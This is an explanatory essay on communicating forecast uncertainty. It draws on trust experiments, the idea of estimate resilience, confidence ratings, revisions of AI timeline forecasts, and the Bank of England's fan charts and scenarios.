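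### When a confident claim turns out wrong

Experiments that measure trust only once miss the main benefit of admitting uncertainty, which comes later. During the pandemic, some experts argued that officials had overstated their confidence and lost public trust when the evidence changed, according to *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), Undark's interview with Charlotte Dries, who led the two studies above.

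Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, tested this in November 2020, before most people knew how well the COVID-19 vaccines worked. They asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing that a new vaccine was either "60% effective" or "between 50% and 70% effective". Participants then imagined reading, a week later, that the best research put the figure nearer 40%.

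At first, both groups trusted the representative equally. Trust fell in both groups after the bad news, but it ended up 0.34 standard deviations lower among people who had heard the confident version. Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell further. People who had heard the range lost less trust even though the range was wrong too, since 40% lies well outside it.

The range may not explain the whole effect. The confident representative also promised that the vaccine "will significantly drive down the infection rate", while the other said that it would "hopefully" do so and explained why the data allowed no better estimate. The explanation or the softer promise may have helped as much as the range. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues found a similar effect in a study of 800 people. A health authority that announced that a vaccine had no link to inflammation of the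 heart muscle kept more trust after the findings changed if it had admitted uncertainty at the start.

These results allow a rough comparison of the costs. Suppose that giving a range immediately costs a forecaster 0.03 standard deviations of trust, as in the pooled results of van der Bles and colleagues, and that a confident claim costs 0.34 if later evidence contradicts it. Giving the range is then the better choice if the chance of contradiction is above

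0.03 / 0.34 ≈ 9%.

A vague sentence lowers trust by 0.21, so the chance would have to be above 62%. These figures come from different experiments, so the exact thresholds are unreliable, but for AI forecasts the chance is easily above the lower one, as the revisions after *AI 2027* showed.

Participants only imagined the week, so the study can't show whether trust recovers or keeps falling over several revisions. That question also matters for central banks that miss their inflation forecasts. Gretton and Mastroianni knew of no research on what happens when the same source repeatedly admits uncertainty.

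### Being trusted and being shared

A forecaster who admits uncertainty can keep readers' trust but still lose some of their attention. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, studied more than two million Twitter messages about research findings posted between 2017 and 2023. They used a language model to score how uncertain each message sounded. When the same user posted a message one standard deviation more uncertain than usual, it got about 4% fewer retweets.

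People may hedge more when a finding is weak or dull, so the team also ran an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote a confident and a hedged version of each of ten messages. Each of 292 people read five confident and five hedged messages. They were 0.22 standard deviations less willing to share the hedged ones and trusted them 0.39 standard deviations less, which suggests that forecasters who are honest about their uncertainty may lose some trust.

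But the experiment compared overstatement with heavy hedging. In one pair of messages, a study either "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic improves protein absorption or "suggests" that it "might potentially" do so. The original message had said only that it "may". The experiment also measured trust in the message, which should be lower if the finding is weak, rather than trust in the researchers. People's willingness to share a message correlated at least as closely with how interesting and useful they thought their followers would find it as with their own trust in it.

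A forecast such as "80% likely between 2027 and 2045" expresses a lot of uncertainty without words like "might". It could well spread better than a hedged sentence, though Stavrova and colleagues did not test numerical ranges. We also can't tell from their 4% how many readers *AI 2027* would have lost with a range in its title, since removing a memorable year from a title is a much bigger change than adding a few cautious words to a post. The loss might be worth accepting anyway, because extra readers who misunderstand the forecast are of doubtful value to someone who wants the public to prepare for AI.

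### Open disagreement and constant revision

AI forecasters disagree in public and often change their minds, and giving a range solves neither problem. Disagreement is probably worse for trust than changing their minds. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a study in which conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer lowered trust in scientists. Trust fell more when researchers or their findings disagreed than when one source changed its advice.

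Hiding the disagreement would be dishonest, and it would be impossible because people in the field argue on social media. Trying to hide it might also backfire. In another study that Gretton and Mastroianni cite, stronger agreement among experts increased support for environmental policies among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who didn't, perhaps because the agreement looked like collusion.

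Forecasters can still state what they agree on before they list their differences. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's three forecasters disagreed widely about when the Automated Coder would arrive, but all of them gave at least a 10% chance that it would arrive by the end of June 2027 and at least about a 10% chance that it would arrive after April 2030. Starting with that would show that all three considered the date uncertain, like the experts who agreed that the link with aluminium was uncertain. This works less well for p(doom), because someone who says 1% and someone who says 95% agree on very little.

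An AI forecaster should warn readers that a date may be revised when first publishing it, rather than after it has moved and newspapers have reported a delay. In one experiment, reminding people how often COVID-19 guidance had changed made experts less credible, but the damage was smaller if people had first read that such changes were expected and a sign of progress. Reassurance given at the same time as the uncertainty seems less effective. In an imagined flu outbreak, a Spanish health ministry that admitted uncertainty lost trust even when it added that nobody ever has perfect knowledge of health risks.

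How much uncertainty to admit may also depend on the audience. In *Too sure or not sure enough?*, Strydhorst and Landrum (2026) had Americans read journalism that presented brain imaging as either full of uncertainty or fairly settled. They suggest that knowledgeable readers trust scientists most when the uncertainty matches the amount those readers will tolerate.

Lifland's own worry concerned a warning that the inputs are intuitive guesses. Such a warning describes the quality of the evidence, so research on ranges can't show how readers would take it. The nearest results concern scientists who admit the limits of their studies. When cancer researchers did so in news articles, college students rated them as more trustworthy and no less expert. A repeat with shoppers found neither a gain nor a loss for the scientists. So a warning might have made readers rely less on the *AI 2027* dates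 without lowering their opinion of Lifland.

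## How to say how stable an estimate is

A forecaster who warns readers that a date may change can also say how much it is likely to change. That depends on the estimate's resilience, which is separate from the estimate itself. For example, two forecasts can both be 50% even though an afternoon of reading would change one and a year of research would barely change the other.

### Two people who both say 50%

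In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished a probability from the amount of evidence behind it, which he called the "weight" of the argument. He imagined drawing a ball from an urn with equal numbers of black and white balls, and from another with unknown proportions. The probability of white is one half in both cases, but more evidence supports the figure for the first urn. New evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability.

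A reader of Lewis's essay traces the idea of resilience to a 1977 paper by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Weight describes how much evidence a forecaster already has, while resilience describes how their estimate will respond to more. The two usually rise together, but a surprising result can add evidence and still leave the forecaster less settled than before.

Suppose that Anna and Ben both give a coin a 50% chance of heads. Anna knows almost nothing about the coin, but Ben has watched hundreds of flips. A beta distribution can describe either belief. It spreads probability over the coin's possible biases using two numbers, a and b, which work like counts of heads and tails already seen. After h more heads and t more tails, the estimate becomes

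(a + h) / (a + b + h + t).

Anna's belief is Beta(2,2) and Ben's is Beta(200,200). If the next four flips all come up heads, Anna's estimate rises to 6/8, or 75%, and Ben's to 204/404, or 50.5%.

| Heads in four flips | Chance of this, according to Anna | Anna's new estimate | Ben's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 25% | 49.5% |
| 1 | 23% | 37.5% | 49.8% |
| 2 | 26% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 23% | 62.5% | 50.2% |
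| 4 | 14% | 75% | 50.5% |

Before the first flip, Anna can calculate that the flips will move her estimate by 13 percentage points on average, while Ben's will move by about 0.2 points. Someone who hears only "50%" from each of them can't tell that Anna is the one to ask again after the flips.

### Why the size of a move is predictable but the direction is not

Anna's five possible new estimates, weighted by their chances, average exactly 50%. For any coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities fit together, this average equals the current estimate. If Anna expected to be at 60% after the flips, she would already have a reason to say 60%. She can expect her estimate to move a long way, but she can't expect it to rise or fall on average.

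This gives a quick check on statements about resilience. Lewis gives the example of a 37% estimate that might go up or down by a factor of two after an hour's thought. If the only possible new figures were 74% and 18.5%, equal chances of each would average about 46%. For the average to be 37%, halving would have to be twice as likely as doubling.

The rule also shows how much revision to expect over the life of a forecast. Since a coherent forecaster can't predict later changes from earlier ones, the expected squares of the changes add up. From a first forecast of p to the final answer, they come to the part of the expected Brier score that nobody can avoid,

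p(1 − p).

For a forecast that starts at 50%, the expected sum of the squared revisions is 0.25. If the forecaster revises it every quarter for five years and news arrives at a steady rate, a typical revision is √(0.25/20), or about 11 points, including the final move to 0% or 100%. Frequent changes of that size are not a sign of incompetence. A forecaster who moved by 30 points every quarter for years would probably be overreacting.

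A forecaster can know in advance that their median date will probably move later, which matters because AI forecasters mostly publish medians. In the earlier lognormal example, which starts in January 2027 with a median wait of five years and a σ of 1, there is a 95% chance that the milestone does not arrive in the first year. If it doesn't, and nothing else changes, the median moves four months later, from January to May 2032. The probability of arrival by the end of 2030 has no such expected drift. It falls from 41% to 38% if the milestone does not arrive in the first year and rises to 100% if it does, and the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is still 41%. A slow drift in someone's median is therefore weaker evidence of bias than a steady drift in their probability for a fixed year.

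### Stating the expected move

Lewis would keep the precise figure and add a second figure for its resilience, because rounding shows that a forecaster is unsure but not how unsure.

When people can look up a quantity's true value, a forecaster can show how stable an estimate is with an ordinary range, such as a 95% interval for someone's height. Probabilities of single events need a different approach, because nobody ever learns what the right probability was. Lewis suggests comparing the estimate with one from a better-informed forecaster, who could be the same person after more work ("12%, but five more hours would probably move me by six points") or someone more skilled ("12%, and I'm 95% sure that the superforecasters' median would be between 0% and 45%"). The forecaster can check both claims by doing the five hours' work or asking the superforecasters.

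The extra figure matters most to someone deciding whether to act now or wait for more research. In the earlier example, if the catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, the policy that halves its risk costs 5. At a risk of 12%, the policy prevents an expected loss of 6, for a net gain of 1. Now suppose a study would move the estimate to either 4% or 20%, with equal chances. At 4% the government would drop the policy and gain nothing, and at 20% it would adopt the policy and gain 5. The average gain with the study is 2.5, so the study is worth 1.5, less its own cost and any harm from the delay.

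Suppose the forecast is 12% and a study could move it only to 11% or 13%. The government would adopt the policy at either figure, so the study would not affect its decision. A study that could move the forecast much further might change the decision, but the current forecast would still be 12%. To choose between commissioning research and acting, the minister therefore also needs to know the forecast's resilience, meaning how little new evidence is likely to change it.

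### Objections, and the case for a range of probabilities

One of Lewis's readers asked whether such statements were too clunky for a public report on, say, climate change. Lewis replied that a major published estimate should already be stable enough that another hour's thought would not change it, so comparing it with one's own later view adds less, though comparing it with the view of an ideal panel of experts would still help. Lewis also accepts that the extra words are wasted when little depends on the number, such as when someone going into town estimates when they will be back.

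Another reader pointed out that resilience has several meanings. A forecaster might change an estimate after learning more over the next year, thinking hard about the question, or hearing from a superforecaster, and the estimate can be stable against one of these but not the others. For example, someone who has thought about their p(doom) for ten years may not expect another week's thought to change it, but an experiment showing that a method of controlling AI works could still change it a great deal. "My estimate is fairly stable" is therefore too vague unless the forecaster says what further work or evidence it is stable against.

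A deeper objection is that the second number may be as much of a guess as the first. Anna's Beta(2,2) belief commits her to a 16% chance that the coin lands heads more than three-quarters of the time, and nothing she knows about the coin supports that figure. Philosophers such as Isaac Levi and James Joyce have argued that people with poor evidence should have a set of probabilities rather than a single one. Such a person might say only that the chance of a milestone by 2030 is between 10% and 80%.

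Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, used a pair of bets to argue against ranges. In a version adapted to the milestone, one bet wins £15 if the milestone arrives by 2030 and loses £10 if it doesn't, and the other wins £15 if it doesn't arrive and loses £10 if it does. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain £5. For someone with a single probability p, the first bet is worth taking if p is above 40% and the second if p is below 60%, so at least one is always worth taking. Someone with a range of 10% to 80% can refuse each bet in turn, because each has an expected loss at one end of the range, and so miss a certain £5. Defenders of ranges reply that a sensible person would look ahead and consider the bets together.

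That reply may save the theory, but it doesn't help a reader who has to make a decision. The minister can't tell from a risk of "2% to 40%" whether to adopt a policy that breaks even at 10%. Lewis's format gives a figure to calculate with and a warning about it, so it is the better choice for most published forecasts. A range of probabilities does suit a group whose members haven't agreed on a figure, as long as readers know that the range shows their disagreement.

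### What "moderate confidence" refers to

Many institutions describe resilience, or something close to it, with a confidence rating. In 2007 American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and with "moderate confidence" that it had not restarted it by mid-2007. The agencies meant these ratings to describe the quality of their sources and reasoning, but a reader could easily take "moderate confidence" to mean a probability of around 60%.

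*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) divides analytic confidence into three parts: the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and the estimate's responsiveness to new information. The last is the opposite of resilience. The table compares this division with three widely used scales, including GRADE, which medical reviewers use to rate research on treatments.

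| | US intelligence | IPCC | GRADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of confidence | Three, from low to high | Five, from very low to very high | Four, from very low to high |
| Reliability of evidence | Quality and quantity of sources | Type, amount, quality and consistency of evidence | Flaws in the studies, and how directly they apply |
| Range of opinion | No separate rating | Agreement, rated separately from evidence | Only as inconsistency between studies |
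| Responsiveness | Not stated | Not stated | Explicit in early definitions |

GRADE's early definitions came closest to Lewis's proposal. A "high" rating meant that further research was very unlikely to change reviewers' confidence in the estimate, and a "low" rating meant that it was very likely to. Later definitions describe how close the true effect probably is to the estimate, so they concern accuracy more than what further research might change.

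An estimate can do well on one of the three parts and badly on the others. If all experts rely on the same weak study, the range of opinion is narrow, but the evidence is unreliable and one good trial could overturn the estimate. A decision-maker can't use a single word such as "moderate" that averages the three. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project could have reported all three for its Automated Coder forecasts. Some of the inputs were guesses, the members' medians ran from November 2027 to January 2030, and Kokotajlo's median had moved by more than half a year since April.

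### What people do with a confidence rating

*Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can use such a rating alongside a chart. Ninety people managed an imaginary Red Cross budget for alpaca farmers in Peru. Blankets cost $1,000 a night, and leaving the animals without them cost $6,000 if the temperature fell below freezing, so blankets were worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six. Participants saw the forecast as a quantile dotplot with 20 dots, first alone and then with a note giving the forecasters' confidence in it as high, medium or low.

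People sent blankets more readily when the confidence rating was lower. They took more risk than was optimal when they saw no rating, and less than was optimal when the rating was low. The comparison with no rating is less reliable, because everyone did those rounds first and might have grown more cautious with practice. About half of the participants barely changed the temperature at which they stopped sending blankets, while 17 raised it by more than 2°F.

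In a second experiment with another 90 people, Padilla and colleagues also varied the spread of the dots. The spread affected decisions more than the rating did. But when participants rated their trust in the forecasts, they relied on the rating and almost ignored the spread. A forecaster who publishes a wide distribution without comment may therefore lead readers to trust it more than intended.

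Whether extra caution is the right response depends on what the rating describes. The participants learned that low confidence meant the dots might not show the true distribution. The real spread could be wider than the chart showed, which makes frost more likely when the central forecast is above freezing. If the forecaster had already allowed for that doubt in the chart, participants would have had no reason to change a decision they had to make that night because of the rating. An AI forecaster should likewise say whether a low rating applies to the model output, which readers should widen themselves, or to an all-things-considered forecast, which they should not widen again.

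Caution was not the whole story in later experiments. Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, ran three studies with 923 people, who decided whether to shut off a power line before high winds. The forecast was a line with a 50% interval around it. A correct decision earned 5 cents, shutting off the line cost 2 cents, and leaving it on in dangerous wind cost 10. With a probability p of dangerous wind, shutting off is the better choice when

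0.05p − 0.02 > 0.05(1 − p) − 0.10p, that is, when p > 35%.

A note that the forecasters had low confidence made people more likely to shut off the line when the chance of dangerous wind was 25%, but less likely to when it was 50% or 75%. In each case, the note made people less likely to follow the chart's recommendation. The earlier experiment could have missed this because it summed up each person's choices as a single switching temperature.

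Reacting to the note was a mistake in this game, because the winds followed the charted probabilities regardless of the rating. Shutting off the line needlessly at 25% lost 2 cents on average, while leaving it on at 75% lost 8. Forecasters who warn of a likely danger from AI therefore have a reason to be careful with the words "low confidence", since an official might take them as permission to wait even though the danger is already likely enough to justify acting.

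A "high confidence" note had almost no effect compared with no note, and "medium" did not differ consistently from "high". Claudia Schneider and colleagues found something similar in 2021, when they showed more than 2,000 Americans a graphic about eye protection and COVID-19. People told that the evidence was of low quality trusted it less and thought eye protection less effective, while those told that it was of high quality responded like those told nothing about quality. In both cases, readers seem to have assumed that the evidence was good unless told otherwise. If readers treat AI forecasts the same way, they will assume that a date with no comment is well supported, and two levels, "low" and everything else, might be nearly as useful as three or five.

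Fygenson and colleagues also tried showing the rating with colour, blur and transparency. Most worked about as well as words. But red, yellow and green suggested danger more than uncertainty, so readers could mistake a red band on an AI timeline for a warning about AI rather than about the forecast.

### How far two forecasters have moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have put together a record of their medians for AGI, which shows how resilient real AI forecasts have been.

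| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 in December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
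| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The table contains 16 changes if a forecast that gives only a year is treated as the middle of that year. The median change is two years. The mean is five years because four early revisions were of ten years or more. Among changes since January 2024, the median is 15 months. These figures exclude the times a forecaster reconsidered and changed nothing, so they measure the size of revisions but not how often to expect them.

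The milestone varied between forecasts. Kokotajlo's November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI, and Lifland's 2021 figure was for "transformative AI". Kokotajlo's first two medians are rough conversions from probabilities of 30% and 40% that AI would match humans by 2040. The change from 2070 to 2050, one of the two largest in the table, came from a ten-point rise in that probability. Forecasters with distant medians could avoid much of this apparent instability by reporting how much they expect their probability for a fixed year to change.

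Revisions of a year or two matter more as the milestone approaches. In January 2025, Kokotajlo's median implied that AGI would be a year and a half away in January 2026. By then, his median had moved to five years away. By the newer estimate, anyone who had planned around the older one had more than three times as long as they thought.

Some of the movement came from changes to the model rather than from events. The model that AI Futures Project released in December 2025 put full coding automation about three to five years later than its predecessor did, largely because its estimate of how much AI would speed up research in the meantime was lower. The forecasts then moved earlier. By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. One reason Kokotajlo and colleagues gave was that METR's time horizon now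 seemed to be doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half.

In August the group reported slightly earlier dates and said that it felt "somewhat more confident". Kokotajlo narrowed the forecast a little because extrapolations from time horizons, company revenue and AI's help with coding all gave nearly the same date. Lifland and colleagues recorded that Halstead, by contrast, lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the 70% given by Halstead's version of the model to 60%, because 70% seemed too confident.

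Less than three months later, METR's report implied a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even in Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive in the group, that speed-up had a chance of under 4%. The agreement between the three methods had been a poor guide to how stable the estimate was. All three used inputs that Kokotajlo had chosen, and their agreement on a date did not extend to what the next piece of evidence would look like.

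A surprise of that size should reduce trust in a model as well as changing its inputs. Suppose that someone was 90% sure of the model in August and gave the other 10% to a rival that put the chance of such a speed-up at 40%. If the speed-up is real, their trust in the model should fall to

(0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.4) ≈ 47%.

METR's estimate was uncertain, so the fall should be smaller in practice. The fall would still be large enough to make the next forecast less resilient than the August one, even though the next forecast rests on more evidence.

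The November revision was large in years but looks less dramatic in probabilities. Kokotajlo's date for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved forward by about a year or more. Lifland's probably moved forward by at least two years, because in August Lifland had not expected even the Automated Coder, which should come earlier, until January 2030. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 23% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything by the end of 2027. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave between 35% and 65%, depending on the forecaster. By the formula above, a coherent forecaster who starts at 23% with 16 months to go should expect revisions of about 18 points a quarter. A 12-point rise to 35% would therefore be ordinary and a 42-point rise to 65% would be a shock, but neither would show that the earlier forecast was foolish.

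With this record, a member of the group could add a sentence to the November forecast: "When I have changed my dates in the past two years, I have usually moved them by a year or more, and a new measurement of how much AI speeds up research could move them that far again by spring." The record is weak evidence for this, since it covers only 16 changes by two colleagues who share a model. But a reader who had seen this sentence would not mistake a later move to 2028 for a broken promise.

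## The Bank of England's use of fan charts and scenarios

Few forecasters have published their uncertainty for as long as the Bank of England, which issues new forecasts every quarter. Its Monetary Policy Committee sets British interest rates to try to keep inflation at 2%. A change in interest rates takes time to affect prices, so the committee needs to forecast inflation up to three years ahead. For about three decades the Bank presented these forecasts as fan charts.

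### How the Bank drew a fan

*Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) describes how the Bank made its inflation fan charts. The committee agreed on the most likely path for inflation (the mode), and the Bank drew coloured bands around it. A narrow band in the middle had a 30% chance of containing the outcome, and the whole fan had a 90% chance. The Bank based the fan's width on its forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to those from 2020, when the pandemic began.

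Committee members could then adjust the fan by judgement. They rarely changed its width but more often gave it a skew, moving probability to one side of the central path. To allow for this, the Bank's curve joined the halves of two bell curves with different spreads. Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 point below it and 1.5 points above. The chance that inflation exceeds 2% is then

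1.5 / (1 + 1.5) = 60%,

and the mean is

2 + √(2/π) × (1.5 − 1) ≈ 2.4%.

A newspaper that printed only the 2% would leave out the committee's view that inflation was more likely to be above that figure than below it.

The Bank's forecasts also assumed that interest rates would follow the path implied by financial markets and that the government would keep to its announced policies. In August 2022 it forecast high inflation and a long recession on the assumption that ministers would do nothing about household energy bills, although most people expected them to act. Anyone who missed that condition misread the forecast, and readers of AI forecasts can make the same mistake by missing a condition such as "if nobody slows development".

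### Bernanke's case against the fan

British inflation reached 11.1% in late 2022. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) found that this was more than 8 percentage points above the forecasts of mid-2021 and attributed about half of the error to energy prices. A symmetrical fan chart would have had to run from about −5% to 11% to include the outcome. Inflation had not risen much above 5% between 2004 and mid-2021, so the Bank's forecasting record could not have contained an upward miss of that size.

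The Bank's directors asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. He found that other central banks had forecast about as badly, but he still recommended dropping the fan charts. He considered past errors a defensible starting point for the width of the fans, though they don't reflect later changes in the economy. The committee's adjustments seemed to him to have little or no basis in data, and so conveyed "a false sense of precision". The charts could also be inconsistent with one another, because a wider fan for inflation should affect the fans for growth and unemployment, and working out how would take hundreds of simulations.

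Bernanke also argued that hardly anyone looked at the charts. Most of the journalists and financial market participants he interviewed thought the charts communicated little, and the media rarely showed them. He proposed replacing them with a regular section on past errors and current risks, together with selected scenarios. A scenario can show why inflation might be high and how the committee would respond, while a fan chart shows only that it might be high. He advised the Bank to keep publishing a central forecast alongside the scenarios, but to give it less emphasis.

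### How Bank watchers replied

In *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell collected responses from nearly thirty people who follow the Bank closely. Kate Barker, a former member of the committee, agreed that the fan charts were probably outdated, but doubted that scenarios would adapt as easily to show uncertainty about how a known shock works through the economy. Charles Goodhart, another former member, thought that choosing among so many possible scenarios would be "even more ad hoc than the fan chart". Michael Grady of Aviva Investors preferred to keep the fan chart and have the Bank explain its forecasts better.

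David Aikman pointed out that a fan chart can be checked over a long period by counting how often inflation fell inside each band, but he saw no clear way to check scenarios. Even for a fan chart, the check is slow. A two-year-ahead forecast overlaps with the next seven quarterly ones, so thirty years of forecasts include only about 15 that do not overlap, and inflation should fall outside a 90% band in one or two of those.

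Aikman also noted that the Bank had based its fan charts on past forecast errors and judgement instead of its economic model, which suggested it had doubts about the model. Scenarios would depend on the model much more. Sushil Wadhwani, also a former committee member, thought few of the benefits would reach the public because only a "tiny cult" reads the Bank's publications.

### Three scenarios and no forecast

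In *Forecasting for Monetary Policy making and communication*, its announcement of the review, the Bank of England promised to act on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. It began to publish more scenarios and stopped presenting the central forecast as the committee's "best collective judgement", instead calling it a baseline that a majority of members found reasonable.

In February 2026 the Bank's baseline forecast was for inflation of about 2% from April onwards. Then war in the Middle East disrupted oil and gas supplies. Inflation in April was 2.8%, and energy prices explained nearly all of the difference. The Bank's next report contained no central forecast. The Bank had omitted one only once before in recent memory, in May 2020, when it published a single "illustrative scenario" because of the pandemic.

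The Bank of England's April 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* instead had three scenarios. They differed in energy prices and in "second-round effects", which arise when inflation leads workers to seek higher wages and companies to raise other prices.

| Scenario | Energy prices | Second-round effects | Peak inflation | Inflation after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | As futures markets expected | None | A little over 3.5% | A little below 2% |
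| B | Similar peak, then higher for longer | Modest | A little over 3.5% | Close to 2% |
| C | Much higher for a long time | Strong | Over 6% | About 2.5% |

The Bank attached no probabilities to its three scenarios. Khaleej Times' *Bank of England holds rates, warns of inflation threat from Iran war* reported that inflation could peak at 6.2% under Scenario C, "the most damaging" of them, but without a probability, readers could not tell how much to worry about that figure.

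### Taylor's defence of a central forecast

In June Alan Taylor, a member of the committee, argued in *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026) that the Bank still needed a central forecast. He accepts that scenarios avoid "the false precision of a single path". But they provide no baseline probabilities, and households and investors usually need some idea of the most likely path to make sense of news. If the Bank does not offer a central forecast, markets and commentators will offer their own.

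Taylor also argued that a central forecast exists whether or not the Bank publishes it. Economists build each scenario by changing something in a central case, so a mistake in the central case affects every scenario. The uncertainty also exists whether or not the Bank shows it: "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there." Leaving out the chart may suggest more precision than the Bank has, and so damage its credibility when a forecast is wrong.

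To show what the Bank had left out, Taylor presented the forecast it would traditionally have published in April and called it Scenario T. The table shows where Scenario T and Scenario M fit. Scenario M comes from a speech by Megan Greene, another committee member.

| Energy prices | No second-round effects | Usual second-round effects | Stronger second-round effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| As futures markets expected | A | T | – |
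| Higher for longer | – | B | M |
| Much higher | – | – | C |

Energy prices and second-round effects increase together across scenarios A, B and C, so readers can't tell how much each contributes to the differences between them. Taylor plotted all nine combinations and found that energy prices accounted for most of the differences in the first year, while second-round effects mattered more in the second and third.

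Taylor described A, B and T as reasonably central. Bank staff had designed C to be at roughly the 95th percentile, based on energy option prices. Taylor suggested giving the public more guidance like this on probabilities. He also repeated Goodhart's warning that people who see an odd number of scenarios tend to assume the middle one is the forecast.

Taylor also criticised the old forecasts. He said that their errors from February 2025 to February 2026 had been persistently one-sided, partly because the Bank assumed that interest rates would follow the market path, which had been a poor predictor for twenty years. He proposed improving the central forecast, since its faults would carry over to the scenarios.

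The Bank of England brought back a central projection in July, with a milder and an adverse scenario beside it. July's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) warned that the three did not reflect "the full distribution of risks". The central projection in November's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) had inflation rising to around 5% by mid-2027. Anyone who had taken Scenario B for a forecast in April would have expected a peak of little more than 3.5%, although the conflict had escalated again since then. The November report also contained two scenarios, but the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, put a single figure in its headline, *Bank pushes up inflation peak to 4.9 per cent*.

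### What people saw in six displays

*Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026), which the Bank published in July, reports two experiments that tested fan charts. The first compared a single forecast line with five other displays. The participants were 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including central bank staff, financial journalists and economics PhD students. They looked at forecasts for invented economies and earned a bonus for correct answers.

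The dot plot showed the best guesses of nine forecasters, so it was not a quantile dotplot. The speedometer was a dial with its needle at the forecast and probabilities printed beside coloured segments. The figures in the table are estimates adjusted for differences between participants.

| Display | Public: ease of understanding (1–7) | Public: found the most likely value | Public: found the right probability | Experts: found the right probability |
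|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 5.2 | 80% | None shown | None shown |
| Fan chart | 4.4 | 79% | 50% | 80% |
| Range | 4.0 | 81% | 17% | 6% |
| Dot plot | 4.2 | 78% | None shown | None shown |
| Box-and-whisker plot | 3.9 | 74% | 42% | 29% |
| Speedometer | 3.5 | 86% | 42% | 65% |

McMahon and colleagues conclude that the fan chart did best overall. Among public participants, its eight-point lead over the box plot and speedometer could be due to chance, and the speedometer did slightly better on the combined accuracy score. But people, especially experts, disliked the speedometer. Half of the public participants failed to find the right probability on the fan chart, even with an explanation of its bands printed above it.

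The single line was the most clearly misleading format. Half of the public correctly said they could not tell how much uncertainty it showed, while the other half thought it showed little. Many people also took the dot plot to mean low uncertainty, though it showed only how much the nine forecasters disagreed. Readers could easily make the same mistake with a chart of several AI forecasters' median dates.

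### What happened when the forecast missed

In the second experiment, a sample of the British public was paid to predict inflation in a simulated economy. McMahon and colleagues report 1,600 participants, but each person played twice and the analysis uses 1,598 observations, so there may have been only about 800 people.

The game had four stages. In the first, participants saw 12 years of inflation and of the central bank's past forecasts, then predicted inflation for the next three years. In the second, they saw the bank's forecast for those years, shown as a single line or as a fan covering 70% or 90% of outcomes, and could revise their predictions. In the third, they learned the first year's inflation, which differed from the forecast by an amount the experimenters varied at random. In the fourth, the bank updated its forecast and participants could revise their predictions once more.

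At the start, 65% of predictions for the final year were within half a percentage point of the best possible forecast. The share rose to 90% once people had seen the bank's forecast, fell to 65% after the miss, and recovered to 84% after the update. A single miss therefore erased the forecast's influence, and the update restored most of it.

The fan chart's effect depended on the kind of miss. McMahon and colleagues call a miss "unlucky" if it moved inflation away from the bank's forecast for the final year. The table compares people who saw a fan chart with people who saw a line.

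| Stage | Effect of the fan on distance from the best forecast, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| After the first forecast | 0.03 further |
| After any miss | 0.01 closer (could be chance) |
| After an unlucky miss | 0.05 closer |
| After a large unlucky miss | 0.12 closer |
| After a large, unlucky, upward miss | 0.25 closer |
| After the update that followed such a miss | 0.04 closer (could be chance) |

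McMahon and colleagues compare the fan to an insurance policy, with a small cost at the start and a large benefit after the worst misses. They think the benefit probably outweighs the cost even if such misses are only occasional. Their figures give a less certain answer. After all other misses, people who had seen the fan were about 0.03 points further from the best forecast. If a share q of misses are of the worst kind, the fan helps on average after a miss when

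0.25q > 0.03(1 − q), that is, when q > 11%.

If the initial loss of 0.03 is also counted, the threshold rises to about 21%. In a simpler version of the analysis, the largest benefit is 0.16 instead of 0.25. The fan is therefore useful protection for forecasters who often miss badly, as AI forecasters have done, but may not be worth having for those who rarely do.

Fans also made people a little more realistic about uncertainty. Participants gave ranges they thought would "almost certainly" contain inflation, but most were narrower than the range covering the middle half of past inflation rates. The average was about 1 point wide, and seeing a 90% fan added about 0.12 points. If inflation follows a bell curve with the historical spread, a 95% range would be about 3.6 points wide, so the fan closed only about a twentieth of the gap. The payment rules rewarded narrow ranges, which may explain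 some of the overconfidence. The 70% fan had little reliable effect on people's ranges, but it protected against misses about as well as the 90% fan.

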